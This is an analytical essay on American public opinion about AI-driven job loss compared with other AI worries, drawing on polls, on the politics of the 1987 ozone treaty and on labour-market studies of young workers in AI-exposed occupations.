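Skin cancer still had political force in 1987. At a congressional hearing that March, the dermatologist Darrel Rigel testified that melanoma cases had risen 83% in seven years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Decision Near on Curbs Against Ozone Depletion*. He offered no evidence that ozone loss had caused the increase, but he gave politicians a way to connect an invisible gas with a disease voters already dreaded. Before Reagan made his decision, the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a strong treaty with an automatic cut of at least half.

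Fear of cancer plausibly explains much of the American boycott and some of how quickly the ban followed. It was at most one of several causes of the treaty. Without that fear, the ozone hole would still have alarmed scientists and DuPont would still have had substitutes to sell, so governments would probably have agreed on controls eventually. But the United States might not have had a law that forced a decision in 1987, and its economists would have had far fewer deaths to weigh against the cost of the controls. The treaty would probably have come later and been weaker.

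## Do people fear for their own jobs or for everyone's?

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, but fewer than a third of workers are worried about their own. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 79% of adults expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years. Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026), also from Gallup, reports that 27% of workers worried about technology making their own job obsolete. Quinnipiac University's March poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found almost the same split, with 70% of adults expecting AI to reduce job opportunities and 30% of workers concerned that it might make their own job obsolete.

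Skin cancer was politically useful because people could imagine getting it themselves, so the comparison with it depends mainly on the smaller figures for people who fear for their own jobs. But a threat to someone's household can also feel personal, and more people report this worry. In June 2026, 53% of Americans feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). Another 37% said they did not worry about this at all.

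### How the answers have changed

Expectations of national job loss have risen quickly, especially among young people. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the United States over the next 20 years (margin of error 1.8 points). Fewer jobs was the answer of 71%, up from 64% in 2024, while 14% were not sure. McClain and Park report that the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% among adults under 30, and from 58% to 63% among those aged 65 and over.

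The numbers vary somewhat with the wording, but a clear majority expects fewer jobs in all these polls. CBS News (2026) asked about the number of jobs available in the country without setting a time limit, and 65% expected a decrease.

Fear for one's own job has followed a less regular path, as the table shows.

| Year | Gallup: adults who expect AI to reduce US jobs | Saad: workers worried about their own job | Quinnipiac University: adults who expect fewer job opportunities | Quinnipiac University: workers concerned about their own job |
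|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 75% | 22% | not asked | 24% |
| 2025 | 73% | 20% | 56% | 21% |
| 2026 | 79% | 27% | 70% | 30% |

Gallup and Quinnipiac both found that slightly fewer workers feared for their own jobs in 2025 than in 2023, and that the share then jumped. Gallup asks only about 500 workers this question, so its seven-point rise is not much larger than chance could produce. Quinnipiac's nine-point rise, from a sample of 800 workers in 2026, makes Gallup's more believable. The long-term trend is clear, since only 13% of workers were worried in 2017, according to Astro Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026), a Malaysian report on the Gallup poll. More than a third of workers aged 18 to 44 are now worried, compared with about a fifth of older workers.

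Workers' fear for their own jobs has grown proportionally faster than pessimism about jobs nationally, although it started much lower. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of workers concerned for their own job rose by over 40% in a year, while the share of adults expecting fewer job opportunities rose by 25%. But most of the concern about one's own job is mild. Only 10% of workers were "very concerned" in March 2026, and 48% were not concerned at all.

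### How much of the gap comes from the questions?

A worker can consistently expect AI to reduce the total number of jobs and expect to keep their own. If AI eliminated one job in ten and created none, nine in ten workers could hold both beliefs and be right.

Gallup has also asked workers how likely they are to lose their own jobs, so this can be checked. In early 2026, roughly 19% thought that new technology, automation or AI was somewhat or very likely to eliminate their job within five years, as Makridis reports in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* (2026). In most of Gallup's surveys since 2023, only 3% to 4% have thought it very likely. If all of the 19% turned out to be right and nobody else lost a job, nearly a fifth of existing jobs would disappear. Unless new jobs replaced them, this would be a disaster for the labour market, and the 79% who expect fewer jobs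 would be right.

Gallup's two questions also cover different time periods. The question about national job loss covers ten years, while the one about people's own jobs asks about things "happening to you, personally, in the near future" (Gallup, 2023). A 60-year-old accountant could expect AI to wipe out her profession and still feel safe because she will have retired by then. The own-job question also mentions technology in general, so a worker might be thinking of a warehouse robot. Quinnipiac names AI and sets no time limit in either question, yet it finds a gap of about the same size, so differences in timing probably don't explain most of it.

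In Rasmussen Reports' *Just 23% Think Artificial Intelligence Could Do Their Job*, 64% of American adults thought AI was likely to be doing most of the country's jobs in 25 years, but only 23% thought it could do theirs. This result is harder to reconcile with accurate beliefs, because if AI does come to do most jobs, many of the people who considered theirs safe will have been wrong. Some of them, though, may have meant only that AI could not do their job yet.

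Better evidence comes from asking the same people about themselves and about society on the same scale. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes a study that did this in October 2025 for Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes tools for improving decisions. The researchers asked 403 participants in the United States how concerned they were about AI's effects on their own lives and on society. More participants reported high concern for society (55%) than for themselves (35%). Concern for society was the higher of the two ratings for 43% of participants, and concern for themselves was higher for only 2.4%. The other 54% gave equal ratings.

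The participants came from Clearer Thinking's own recruitment platform and may not represent the country, but that can't explain a ratio as lopsided as 18 to 1. A bigger limitation is that the two questions covered AI in general. Misinformation and authoritarian control were among the participants' greatest worries, and both mainly harm whole societies, so the gap might be smaller for jobs. Over half of the participants made no distinction between themselves and everyone else.

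The wording of the question may explain a good deal of the 53% household figure. If 30% of workers feared for their own jobs, and one partner's fear were independent of the other's, the chance that at least one partner in a two-earner couple was afraid would be 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. This is only an illustration, since many households have fewer than two earners and partners tend to share their worries, but it shows that asking about a household can nearly double the number without any worker being more afraid. The household poll may also have counted very slight worry. Quinnipiac's figure would have been 51% if it had included workers who were "not so concerned" and left out only those "not concerned at all".

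Two other polls found widespread worry, but neither clearly measures people's fear of losing their own jobs to AI. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) reports that about 70% of registered voters were concerned that AI could replace their jobs, including 36% who were very concerned. However, many registered voters are retired, and the chart of the results is labelled as concern about AI replacing workers, so many respondents were probably thinking of workers in general. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Workers Are Worried Their Skills Won't Keep Up* (2026) reports that 58% of workers fear becoming obsolete because they lack the skills they need. That fear could have many causes besides AI.

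The usual figures may also be too low. Gallup and Quinnipiac ask only people with jobs about the threat to their own work, so they miss students who expect to find no opening when they graduate. Young people are the most pessimistic about job opportunities, with 81% of Quinnipiac's youngest group (born between 1997 and 2008) expecting fewer of them. Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026) also found that unemployed workers were more likely than employed ones to feel that AI was already harming their line of work.

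### Why people expect to be spared

Psychologists have known for decades that people tend to think misfortunes are more likely to happen to others. In *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (1980), Neil Weinstein asked American college students to compare their chances of various events with those of their classmates. On average, they rated themselves less likely than their classmates to suffer the bad events, which cannot be true of a whole class. The bias was stronger for events students thought they could control and for events whose typical victim they could clearly picture.

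Both conditions could easily apply to AI. Workers may believe that learning new skills will protect them and picture the typical victim as a translator or a call-centre agent. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor who commented on the results for Quinnipiac, said people seemed more willing to predict a tougher job market than "to picture themselves on the losing end of that disruption".

Another explanation is that people's beliefs about the threat to their own jobs and to everyone's come from different sources. Tom Tyler and Fay Lomax Cook argued in *The Mass Media and Judgments of Risk* (1984) that news coverage often changes how common people think a danger is in society without changing how much they fear it for themselves. A nurse who reads every week about layoffs at software companies, but sees nothing similar in her hospital, may come to think job loss is more common in the country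 without worrying more about her own job.

The evidence on people who use AI fits this explanation fairly well. Makridis found that workers who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely to fear losing their jobs within five years as those who used it a few times a month or year. People in occupations where AI can do more of the tasks were also more afraid. Optimism about oneself should not, on its own, produce such a large difference between frequent and occasional users. But frequent users may also have the kinds of job that AI threatens most, so their fear may not come from using it.

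Similar gaps appear in questions unrelated to AI. The Texas Politics Project's *June Poll Finds a Competitive U.S. Senate race in Texas* (2026) found that 54% of Texas voters thought the national economy was worse than a year earlier, but only 39% said the same of their own situation. Slightly fewer also said that they were personally better off (22%) than that the nation was (26%), so they were not simply more positive about themselves. The main difference was that twice as many chose "about the same" for themselves as for the nation. People seem to think their own lives change less than the country does, for better or worse.

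A British survey offers a weaker hint that people's optimism about themselves has limits. King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people in the United Kingdom aged 16 and over that April, and 41% said they were afraid of AI. Only 27% thought it would improve their own lives, about the same as the 28% who thought it was positive for the country. If people expected to do better than their neighbours, the first figure might have been higher. However, these questions were about AI's benefits, and someone can expect to escape the harm without expecting to gain.

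### Can worry about other people's jobs move politics?

Worry about the country can affect elections even when few people feel threatened themselves. In *Sociotropic Politics* (1981), Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet found that Americans' votes followed their views of the national economy more closely than changes in their own finances. People can vote this way without being altruistic. A voter whose hours have been cut may blame her employer, and reasonably treat the national economy as a better guide to how well the government is doing.

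The political scientist Gerald Kramer objected in 1983 that such surveys can hide self-interest. People's incomes change for many reasons no government controls, such as illness or retirement, so a weak link between personal finances and votes does not show that voters ignore the harm governments do to them. His objection makes it harder to say how much personal loss matters, but it does not rule out that national conditions matter too.

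These findings may not fully apply to AI, because Kinder and Kiewiet studied how voters judged governments for an economy they had already lived through, whereas most of the worry about AI and jobs concerns the future. In a YouGov survey described by Fortune (2026), few workers said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. For the findings to apply, voters would also have to hold politicians responsible for what companies do with the technology. That seems possible, since 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, but people can want more regulation without basing their vote on it.

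Party loyalty may affect even people's answers about their own households. In the Reuters poll, 61% of Democrats worried about AI taking a job in their household, compared with 47% of Republicans. The worry varied little by age, sex or education. Democrats may have jobs that are more exposed to AI, but people also tend to be gloomier about the economy when the other party holds the White House.

If voters respond out of concern for society rather than for themselves, job loss could still help put AI on the political agenda. But it would work differently from skin cancer in Solomon's account, where people responded to a personal threat. Job loss would also lose much of its advantage over catastrophic risk, because a catastrophe would harm society too. Its remaining advantage would be that it is easier to picture.

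Personal fear has its own drawback because people can act on it privately. Makridis compared the same workers at different times and found that they were about four percentage points more likely to be looking for another job when they thought theirs was at risk. They were also more burnt out and less engaged. This method rules out fixed differences between workers, such as a gloomy temperament, but a bad year at the company could still explain all of these changes. Workers who felt respected, or believed their employer cared about their wellbeing, were six or seven percentage points less likely to fear displacement, so an employer might be able to calm its staff without changing anything about the AI.

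### Was skin cancer any more personal?

The optimism that Weinstein described could also have affected fear of skin cancer. People could think of it as something that happened to sunbathers, and they could limit their own exposure by wearing a hat. The spray-can boycott is not a measure of how many Americans feared for themselves, because the shoppers' motives are unclear.

Still, thinning ozone was probably harder to dismiss as somebody else's problem than job loss from AI is. Everyone lives under the ozone layer, and a fair-skinned person had no obvious reason to think her skin would be spared, whereas workers can often point to some part of their job that they think needs a human. Cancer can also frighten people even when the odds are low, as Solomon observed. Losing a job is serious, but most people expect to find another, so they may need to think it fairly likely before it frightens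 them.

Americans who worried about ozone could also do something about the cause by buying a different deodorant. But the workers most afraid of AI tend to be those who use it most, and many of them presumably cannot stop using it without putting their jobs at greater risk.

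## Is job loss the public's main worry about AI, or does the question make it so?

Job loss ranks at or near the top in most polls that ask Americans to rate a list of harms from AI. Whether it comes first depends on what else is on the list and whether people can choose several harms or only one. Answers about the largest dangers depend even more on the wording. In late 2025, 27% of Americans worried about AI "going rogue", while in September 2026, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Opinion may have changed between the two polls, but differences between the questions probably explain much of the gap.

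### Twenty harms, rated one at a time

The best evidence that job loss is the main worry comes from a survey commissioned by Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025 for a series called the Anthropic Public Record. Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms, marked each one that concerned them personally, and then rated how worried they were on a five-point scale.

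Job loss worried 64% of respondents. Cognitive dependency, in which people rely on AI so much that they can no longer think for themselves, worried 56%, and misinformation worried 52%. Job loss was the top worry in every state and among both Democrats and Republicans. AI "going rogue" came last at 27%, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*, which reproduces Anthropic's chart.

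With a sample this large, chance cannot explain a lead of eight points. But Anthropic counted people as worried if they chose anything above the lowest point on the scale, so somebody slightly uneasy about layoffs counted as much as somebody extremely worried about them. The ranking therefore shows how many people share each worry, not how strongly they feel it.

Anthropic describes the leading fear as a worry that AI "will displace jobs", which could mean the respondent's own job or other people's. The distinction seems to matter, because people who used AI at work every day were less worried (54%) than people who never used it (70%), but Makridis found that frequent users were more afraid when Gallup asked workers about their own jobs. Both results could be right, since a programmer who uses AI all day might feel hopeful about the economy but nervous about her own job, while a retired neighbour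 who has never tried it might worry about jobs for the young.

Anthropic has an interest in the results. It sells AI to businesses, and its announcement ends by promoting its own policy proposals, including one on preparing for job displacement. It did publish the unflattering finding that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about the technology. Any bias is more likely to be in which 20 harms it chose and how it described them. The phrase "going rogue", for example, may remind people of films and make the danger seem silly.

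### Lists on which something else comes first

In August 2025, a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 American adults found that 71% were concerned about AI putting too many people out of work permanently (Ipsos, *Most Americans support government regulation of AI*, 2025). But 77% worried that people could use AI to stir up political chaos (Reuters, carried by BusinessWorld). The poll also asked about AI's military uses, electricity consumption and effect on relationships (Davis, *Over 70% of Americans Fear AI Replacing Jobs*, 2025).

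The Reuters story links the worry about political chaos to realistic videos of events that never happened. Anthropic's list included misinformation, but only 52% worried about it. Political chaos is a frightening outcome and misinformation is one of its possible causes, so the wording could explain some of the difference.

The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Its report, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), found that 60% were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about AI causing mass unemployment. A three-point gap in a pooled sample does not establish the order of these worries in any one country. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, note that labour protections are generally stronger in Europe, so job loss may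 well have led in the United States.

Seismic wants the public to press for action on AI, and its founder describes five groups of people as "tinder-dry", so it has a reason to present worry as widespread. It has less reason to favour relationships over jobs, since it sees both as good subjects for a campaign. Other evidence suggests that the worry about relationships is real. In a Pew Research Center (2025) survey of 5,023 American adults that same month, 50% expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships and 5% expected it to make them better.

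Job loss ranked lower when people had to choose a single top worry. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 29% were most concerned about higher electricity costs, 24% about blackouts and 21% about job loss. The same poll asked people whether they would support a data centre in their area, and whether they would still support it if it added $5 or $50 to their monthly energy bill. Anyone who answered those questions first was already thinking about electricity when choosing a top worry. Most lists of AI harms also leave out blackouts, so people choosing from those lists cannot pick them.

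Job loss also missed the top four harms in a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics. The leading ones were disinformation, use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime, followed by worse customer service (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). Worry about jobs has grown since then, at least in the United States, but job elimination ranked only fourth of 16 harms in the October 2025 Clearer Thinking study that Travis M. describes.

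### Ten people, two rankings

Job loss can rank first in one poll and third in another even if nobody changes their mind. In the table, ten invented people rate their worry about three harms from 1 (not worried) to 5 (extremely worried).

| Number of people | Misinformation | Job loss | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a pollster asks ten people to rate possible harms from AI and, as Anthropic did, counts everyone who rates a harm at 2 or higher. Job loss comes first with nine people, ahead of misinformation with four and extinction with three. If she instead asks them for their single biggest worry, misinformation gets four votes, extinction three and job loss two, and one person names nothing. Job loss drops to third because almost everyone worries about it moderately but few worry about it most.

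Now suppose she keeps the single choice but splits misinformation into two items, fake videos and false news stories, and its four supporters divide evenly between them. Extinction comes first with three votes, and job loss ties for second. If people had rated every item separately, they would not have had to choose between the two, although each narrower item might still have worried fewer people.

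The same thing can happen when researchers sort open-ended answers into categories. In 2024 O’Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. About 11% of the answers concerned malicious use, 10% misuse, 9% misinformation, 7% jobs and 3% existential risk. O’Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the attention that AI safety specialists give to long-term dangers. But another 4% of the answers concerned alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems share human values and whether people can control them. Combining this category with existential risk gives up to 7%, about the same as jobs. Combining malicious use with misuse would give about 20%, so job loss would still be far from first.

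### Concern about human survival

When Quinnipiac University asked Americans directly in September 2026 how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 38% said very concerned and 35% said somewhat concerned. The university has no obvious stake in the answer. But people could express alarm without weighing it against other problems, and the poll followed widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents.

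The question also covered every way AI might threaten survival. When respondents had to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents. Anthropic's much lower figure is probably due in part to its asking about "going rogue" separately from dangers such as terrorism.

Concern was already high before 2026. In the August 2025 Ipsos poll, 67% said AI would have unpredictable consequences that people would be unable to control. This was only four points below the figure for job loss, whereas "going rogue" was 37 points below job loss in Anthropic's survey three months later. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reports that 85% of Americans were concerned about this in the same summer. Losing oversight could mean a machine takeover or a bank letting software reject loan applications, so it is easy to be concerned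 about.

A majority can also report worry when the question's wording is closer to "going rogue". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried in September 2026 that AI models would act on their own to harm people. That poll came ten months after Anthropic's, so it is hard to separate the effect of plainer wording from a real increase in fear.

Differences in wording also make trends hard to establish. Trippenbach and colleagues say that concern about losing control of AI was holding steady in 2025, at around 60%. They base this on various polls, including Seismic's, rather than one question repeated over several years. Seismic's fieldwork lasted a single month, so it cannot show a trend by itself. Concern may have been steady, but comparing different polls is a poor way to tell, because a change in wording can move the answer by twenty points or more.

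### Worrying is not the same as likely

Far fewer people think extinction is likely than say they are concerned about it. In early summer 2026, the online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters, and 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

This is compatible with Quinnipiac's 73%. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had earlier asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) reports that the median estimate was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. Someone who gave the median answer could truthfully tell one pollster that extinction was unlikely and another that she was very concerned, because a 15% chance that everyone dies is a good reason for concern.

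News reports can blur this difference. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) says about two-thirds of the people in a September poll warned of "moderate risk". Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) describes what appears to be the same result as fear. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), which names Politico as the source of the poll, describes it as terror. Seeing a moderate risk is a judgement about likelihood, which people can make without being terrified.

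The period a question covers can also change which harm seems more likely. A disaster with a 0.5% chance of happening in any given year has about a 2.5% chance of happening at least once in five years and a 39% chance in a century. For a wave of layoffs with a yearly chance of 20%, the chance rises from 67% to near certainty. Lengthening the period makes the disaster about sixteen times as likely but the layoffs only one and a half times as likely. Few respondents do this arithmetic, but a question about the next century gives them a reason to consider dangers they would dismiss over five years.

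The period a question asks about may also affect where AI ranks among other issues. In a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First, just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security (GZERO Media, 2026). In The Argument's poll, only 6% of American voters listed AI as one of their top two issues. Asking about the future probably makes AI seem more important, but the polls also differ in the countries they covered and in how many issues people could choose.

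### Answers in people's own words

Pollsters can avoid suggesting a harm by offering no list. In summer 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Elsey and Moss estimate from the answers that 9% of British adults would name AI. Climate change came first at 58%, ahead of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%) and cosmic events such as asteroid strikes (25%). The order depends on how the answers are grouped, though. When Elsey and Moss combined weapons of mass destruction with war in general, and climate change with other environmental problems, the weapons and war category came first, at 75% to 65%.

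In 2023, YouGov gave Britons a list of possible causes and let them choose up to three. About 17% chose AI or robots. Most people seem to have picked only two items, which should have lowered every percentage, and climate change was indeed much lower at 38%. But AI's share was still nearly twice as high as in the open question. Elsey and Moss suggest two explanations, both of which they call speculative. People may not think of AI until they see it on a list and then find it plausible, or they may think of it but fear looking silly if they write it down.

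Rethink Priorities wanted the results partly to help decide whether and how to talk to the public about AI risk. That gives it an interest in the subject, but not clearly in a high or a low number. A more serious limitation is that the question compares AI with other causes of extinction, so the answers don't show whether people worry more about extinction or unemployment. The answers are also more than two years old, and AI has been in the news a lot since then.

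Open questions about the harms of AI do allow that comparison, but their wording matters too. Job loss was a top theme across parties in the answers quoted in Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future*, and misinformation was the second major theme. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), Americans who explained why they thought AI was unsafe mainly cited inaccurate information, malicious use, and too little control and regulation. Few people would call a layoff "unsafe", so the word may have made them less likely to mention jobs. When Pew asked Americans to name AI's biggest risks, their top concerns were about personal and social degradation, according to a summary by the podcast host Robert Wiblin.

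Wording probably has such large effects because many people have no settled opinion about AI. Eileen Yam, who studies public opinion at Pew, told 80,000 Hours that AI is not at the front of most people's minds, so Pew words its questions carefully and often offers "not sure" as an answer. On some questions, around a fifth of respondents choose it. Without that option, some of them would presumably pick whichever answer sounds reasonable. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of surveys from the United States and Britain, found that the balance between concern and optimism can vary between surveys.

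### Many worries, few priorities

Job loss is clearly one of the public's main worries, since it ranks high on lists that differ in length, wording and sponsor. The evidence that it is *the* main worry is weaker and depends heavily on Anthropic's survey. The evidence that people care little about catastrophe is weaker still. Quinnipiac found in March that only 30% of workers were concerned about AI making their own job obsolete, and in September that 73% of adults were concerned about human survival. If campaigners considered only how many people are worried, they would have little reason to talk about jobs instead of extinction.

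The better argument for talking about jobs is that people may care about them enough to act. Rating questions test this poorly, because respondents can say they are concerned about everything. Trippenbach and colleagues later made people choose between campaign messages, and those about jobs did much better than those about extinction, but a message can persuade people who aren't strongly worried about its subject.

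Polls that ask people to compare AI with other problems come closer to measuring salience. In the five countries Seismic surveyed, people ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The concern about unemployment is a good sign for anyone hoping to reach the public through jobs, since people already care about it whatever its cause. The results are much less encouraging for appeals about extinction. In The Argument's poll, more than nine in ten of the voters who thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct left it out of their top two issues. That group made up a quarter of all voters.

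## Is AI taking jobs yet, and does worry follow the evidence?

Economists had found no widespread job loss from AI in the United States by late 2026, though AI has probably made it harder for some young people to get hired. Unemployment was only 4.1% in October, when the economy added 165,000 jobs (Blake, 2026, *List of companies laying off employees in December*). Worry partly follows the evidence. People whose work AI can do are more worried than others, and fear of being unable to find a job has grown while hiring has been weak. But people tend to believe bleak forecasts, and people in Britain are much more likely than employers there to think AI is mainly replacing workers.

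### Young workers in exposed occupations

The main evidence that AI is displacing workers comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, tracked millions of American workers through ADP, the country's largest provider of payroll software. In August 2026, the three Stanford economists extended the study through June 2026. They sorted occupations by *exposure*, the share of their tasks that AI could do or that people already use it for. High exposure does not necessarily lead to displacement. Smith (2026) reports in *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* that men's employment has grown in the most exposed occupations, and faster than women's.

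Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It grew by about 10% in the other three fifths over the same period. These figures come from a summary of the new results by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*.

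The table shows how such a comparison works, with employment in November 2022 set to 100. The numbers for young workers are real, while those for older workers are invented but fit the study's finding that experienced workers show no comparable gap.

| Group | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Young, high exposure | 100 | 89 |
| Young, low exposure | 100 | 110 |
| Older, high exposure | 100 | 106 |
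| Older, low exposure | 100 | 108 |

If young workers in exposed occupations had kept pace with other young workers, there would be 110 of them instead of 89, so their employment is 19% lower (89 ÷ 110 = 0.81). The same comparison for older workers gives a gap of 2% (106 ÷ 108 = 0.98). The gap is therefore 17 percentage points larger for young workers.

Comparing young workers with each other removes the effect of anything that hit all of them equally, such as a bad year for beginners. Subtracting the gap among older workers removes the effect of anything that hit exposed occupations at every age, such as lower demand for software. The remaining 17 points must come from something that specifically affected young people in exposed occupations, and AI is one candidate.

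Other details of the study are fairly consistent with AI being the cause. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where workers use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they use it to complement their work. Young people also lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which AI systems can learn. Experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on knowledge people pick up through practice.

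The gap has grown from 15% in the data for July 2025, mostly because employers hired fewer young people rather than laid more off. It is still too small to have much effect on total employment, because people aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of the workers in the sample in November 2022 (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). Even if all of them had been in highly exposed occupations, the missing jobs would amount to about 1.6% of the total.

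### Could higher interest rates have produced the same gap?

Suppose a group of software companies recruits 25 people a year at the age of 22, and everyone stays. Each recruit turns 26 after four years, so the companies always employ 100 people aged 22 to 25. Then borrowing becomes expensive, or the companies realise they hired too many people during the pandemic, and they cut recruitment to 22 a year. Four years later they employ 88 people in that age group, although they have fired nobody. Their earlier recruits have moved into the older group and keep its numbers up.

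If young people's employment in restaurants and care homes grew by 10% over the same four years, the gap would be 1 − 88 ÷ 110, or 20%. That is almost exactly the gap Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, but in this example AI did not cause it. Subtracting the gap among older workers would not remove it, because the companies saved money by hiring fewer junior workers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation and found that the gap remained when they excluded technology firms and computer occupations, and when they adjusted for how strongly higher interest rates affected different jobs. Overhiring also looks like a less likely cause because, by November 2022, young workers in exposed occupations had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to other young workers.

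They also point out that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in the example a single cut in recruitment keeps shrinking the age group for four years. A cut at the end of 2022 would therefore still be widening the gap in mid-2026.

The study has other weaknesses, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. The gap shrinks when they account for education, is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and began to open before generative AI was in wide use. In the November 2025 version, they estimated a relative decline of 16% after accounting for changes at each firm. The equivalent estimates in the new version also show a decline but depend more on how they set up the calculation. They describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

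Timing is a problem for other studies too. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes work by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job advertisements fell more in exposed occupations, but that the decline began in 2022. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites studies in the United States and Britain that found less hiring of young people in exposed jobs, also starting in 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so it cannot have caused a decline that began earlier that year.

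Employers may also cut hiring because of AI before AI can do the work. The data company Revelio Labs notes in *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) that this anticipation is hard to distinguish from actual adoption. If a firm turns down a graduate because it expects AI to reduce its need for juniors next year, the graduate has still lost an opportunity to AI, but the firm may be wrong and start hiring again.

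AI probably accounts for some of the gap, because interest rates do not easily explain why young people did worst where workers use AI to automate tasks. Nobody has shown whether AI accounts for most of the gap.

### Studies that find little effect

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, looks at the whole labour market instead of one age group. It tracks the share of workers in each occupation to see whether people have moved out of the jobs most at risk. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, by the researchers behind the lab's first report, describes broad stability in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The lab's October 2026 analysis again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

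This is good evidence against mass displacement, but the method could easily miss what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. If companies hire fewer junior programmers and keep more senior ones, programmers' share of the workforce stays the same. The mix would also stay the same if every occupation shrank at once, although low unemployment makes that implausible for now.

The most informative study from outside the United States is Danish. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) summarises work by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found the same pattern by age, but the pattern was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. If AI were the cause, young people should have done worse at the firms that encouraged it. The comparison is imperfect, because a firm can encourage staff to use a chatbot without changing whom it hires, or replace junior staff with software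 without encouraging anyone to use AI. Still, the finding suggests that something besides AI has made life harder for young workers.

Two American papers on graduates appeared in September 2026 and seem to disagree. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used a monthly government survey and found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment that summer, compared either with earlier summers or with older graduates and young people without degrees. The unemployment rate was nearly two percentage points higher when it included graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one, but there was still no significant increase that summer.

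*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, looks at what people studied. Among new graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because some went into lower-paying sectors. Both papers could be right, because an average over all graduates can hide losses among computer science graduates, and one who takes a job in a shop does not count as unemployed.

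Economists who find harm also disagree about its form. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations before and after 2023 and found that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in those most exposed to AI, with no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found fewer young people in work but little change in base pay. The results may differ partly because Edlich and Slok looked at whole occupations, in which older workers outnumber the young. Even so, the disagreement is a reason not to rely heavily on any one study.

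### Which layoffs do employers blame on AI?

Employers' explanations suggest a faster change. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of the total, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). They blamed it for 54,694 in the same months of 2025.

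The increase looks less dramatic beside total job cuts and job growth. Employers announced 692,510 cuts in those eleven months, 41% fewer than a year earlier (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Cuts for reasons other than AI therefore fell by about half, from 1.1 million to 550,000, largely because government cuts had been unusually high in 2025. The cuts employers blamed on AI over the eleven months were also fewer than the jobs the economy added in October alone.

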